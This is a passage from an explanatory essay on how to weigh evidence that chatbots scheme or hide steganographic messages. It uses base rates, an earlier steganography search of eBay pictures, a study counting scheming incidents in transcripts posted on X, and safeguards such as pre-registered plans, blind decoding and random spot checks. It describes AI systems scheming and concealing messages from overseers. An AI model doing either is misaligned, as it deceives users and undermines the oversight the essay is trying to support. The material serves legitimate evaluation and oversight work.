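| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Nobody knows which row applies to chatbots.

Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, investigated press reports that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites. They downloaded two million pictures from eBay auctions, and their program flagged about 17,000 as possibly containing hidden messages. They then tried to guess the passwords for the 15,000 pictures that seemed to come from one particular hiding program. They also planted pictures with known messages among them. Their computers found the passwords for the planted pictures but found no genuine messages.

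Strong passwords would have defeated this search, but Provos and Honeyman cite a study in which nearly 25% of passwords were easy to guess. If the same were true here, the search would have had only about a 1 in 300 chance of missing all of twenty real messages.

The program had raised no false alarms on about 1,500 pictures from a digital camera, but it flagged about 1% of the pictures on eBay, many of which were of much lower quality. The camera pictures were therefore poor negative controls. For a chatbot, the controls should be ordinary transcripts in the same languages and on the same subjects as the suspicious ones.

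A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would reduce the 1,094 alarms to about 90 real cases and ten false ones. Running the first program again would not help, because it would make the same mistakes.

### Strict proof or early warning

People who agree on these numbers can still disagree about how to respond to an alarm that is probably false. Summerfield and colleagues want stricter proof before researchers claim that models scheme. They reject the argument that researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. They say that judging evidence by the importance of the outcome encourages groupthink and confirmation bias, and that unreliable work harms the whole field's credibility. They compare a single incident to a tennis player calling an opponent's good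 serve out. We can't tell from one bad call whether the player is cheating or made a mistake.

The case for early warning is that waiting can do harm. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that people might not notice scheming when it first occurs and that solutions could take time, so some of the research should begin before the evidence is firm. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, acknowledge that experiments on scheming are often artificial and don't show how common it is in real life. They conclude that somebody should monitor real conversations, and do it quickly. The EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report serious incidents, but in an emergency the information might be needed within hours.

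Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on the social network X, and identified 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Greater publicity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but wider use of agents might. As with the posts about gambling phrases, we can't use these incidents to estimate how common the behaviour is. But the method can provide an early warning by finding cases that deserve investigation.

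One well-documented example is enough to refute a company's claim that its model never hides messages. A long, readable hidden message also proves that the model can write one, but not that it does so often or without encouragement.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates the probability of a claim from the decision to act on it. The probability should depend only on the evidence, whereas the decision also depends on the costs. If p is the share of alarms that are right, checking an alarm is worthwhile when

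```
p × cost of missing a real case > cost of checking
```

With p at 9%, a check is justified if missing a real case would be at least about 12 times as bad as spending the time on the check. A day of reading logs easily meets this condition if a missed case would mean an agent leaking passwords. High stakes are a good reason to investigate weak evidence, but they don't make it stronger. Publicly accusing a company of secret messages requires a much higher p, because a false accusation does much more damage than an unnecessary check.

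A middle course is to publish an early report and label it exploratory. The report describes the pattern, how the author found it, how much text they searched, and which result in a new test would count against the idea. Vaccaro argues that the label also benefits the discoverer, because a surprising result becomes much more credible if a planned follow-up confirms it. Summerfield and colleagues accept that less thorough reports are sometimes justified, since models improve every few months and a full set of controls takes time, but they think the field favours speed too much.

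Labels tend to get lost, however. Summerfield and colleagues mention a widely cited post by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. Apollo describes the post's analysis as less rigorous than a published paper would be, but such a warning can't prevent others from citing the result as established. Something similar happened to WRR's paper. According to Kass, the journal published it hoping somebody would investigate, but Drosnin's bestseller reached the public before the rebuttal did. The label should therefore be in the title, and the author should arrange the follow-up before publishing. Testing the chatbot's paragraphs would take a day or two, so a user with such a claim has little reason to publish first.

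### What users and laboratories can check

Users can apply most of the safeguards without special access. They can write a plan, generate new answers, shuffle the paragraphs and report everything they tried. They should also save the whole conversation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider a public link to a chat more reliable than a screenshot, because it usually shows more of the exchange and the user can't alter it. The link may not include standing instructions the user gave the chatbot elsewhere, so the user should publish those too. Without the model's weights and logs, though, users can often prove that a pattern exists but not explain it.

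A laboratory is better placed to explain the pattern, but outsiders then have to rely on private data from a party with an interest in the outcome. A company may prefer to find nothing because hidden messages would embarrass it, or to find something sensational because that would attract attention. An independent re-run would help, but the companies control access to their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators can only send prompts to a model and read its answers, and that they depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Some have therefore called for a safe harbour to protect them from both.

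According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome outside evaluators on their premises, and a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for this. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what such evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. That concern is legitimate, but if a company can block unfavourable findings, readers will see only the favourable ones, just as they would with a researcher who hides failed experiments.

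Outside evaluators may have biases too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about the dangers of AI. Evaluators who expect to find hidden messages need a dated plan and blind decoding as much as companies that hope to find none.

Several safeguards work even if the data must stay private. Before a study, a laboratory can publish a hash of its plan, a short string of characters that a program computes from the text. The hash reveals practically nothing about the plan, but if anyone later changes a single letter, the hash no longer matches. An outsider can also test whether the laboratory can tell ordinary transcripts from transcripts with planted messages by giving it a mixture of the two.

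For a spot check, the outsider should choose at random which of the laboratory's transcripts to read. If 1% of them contradict the laboratory's account, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those. The outsider can keep the contents secret and still publish how many transcripts contradicted the account, if the laboratory agreed to this before anyone knew the number.
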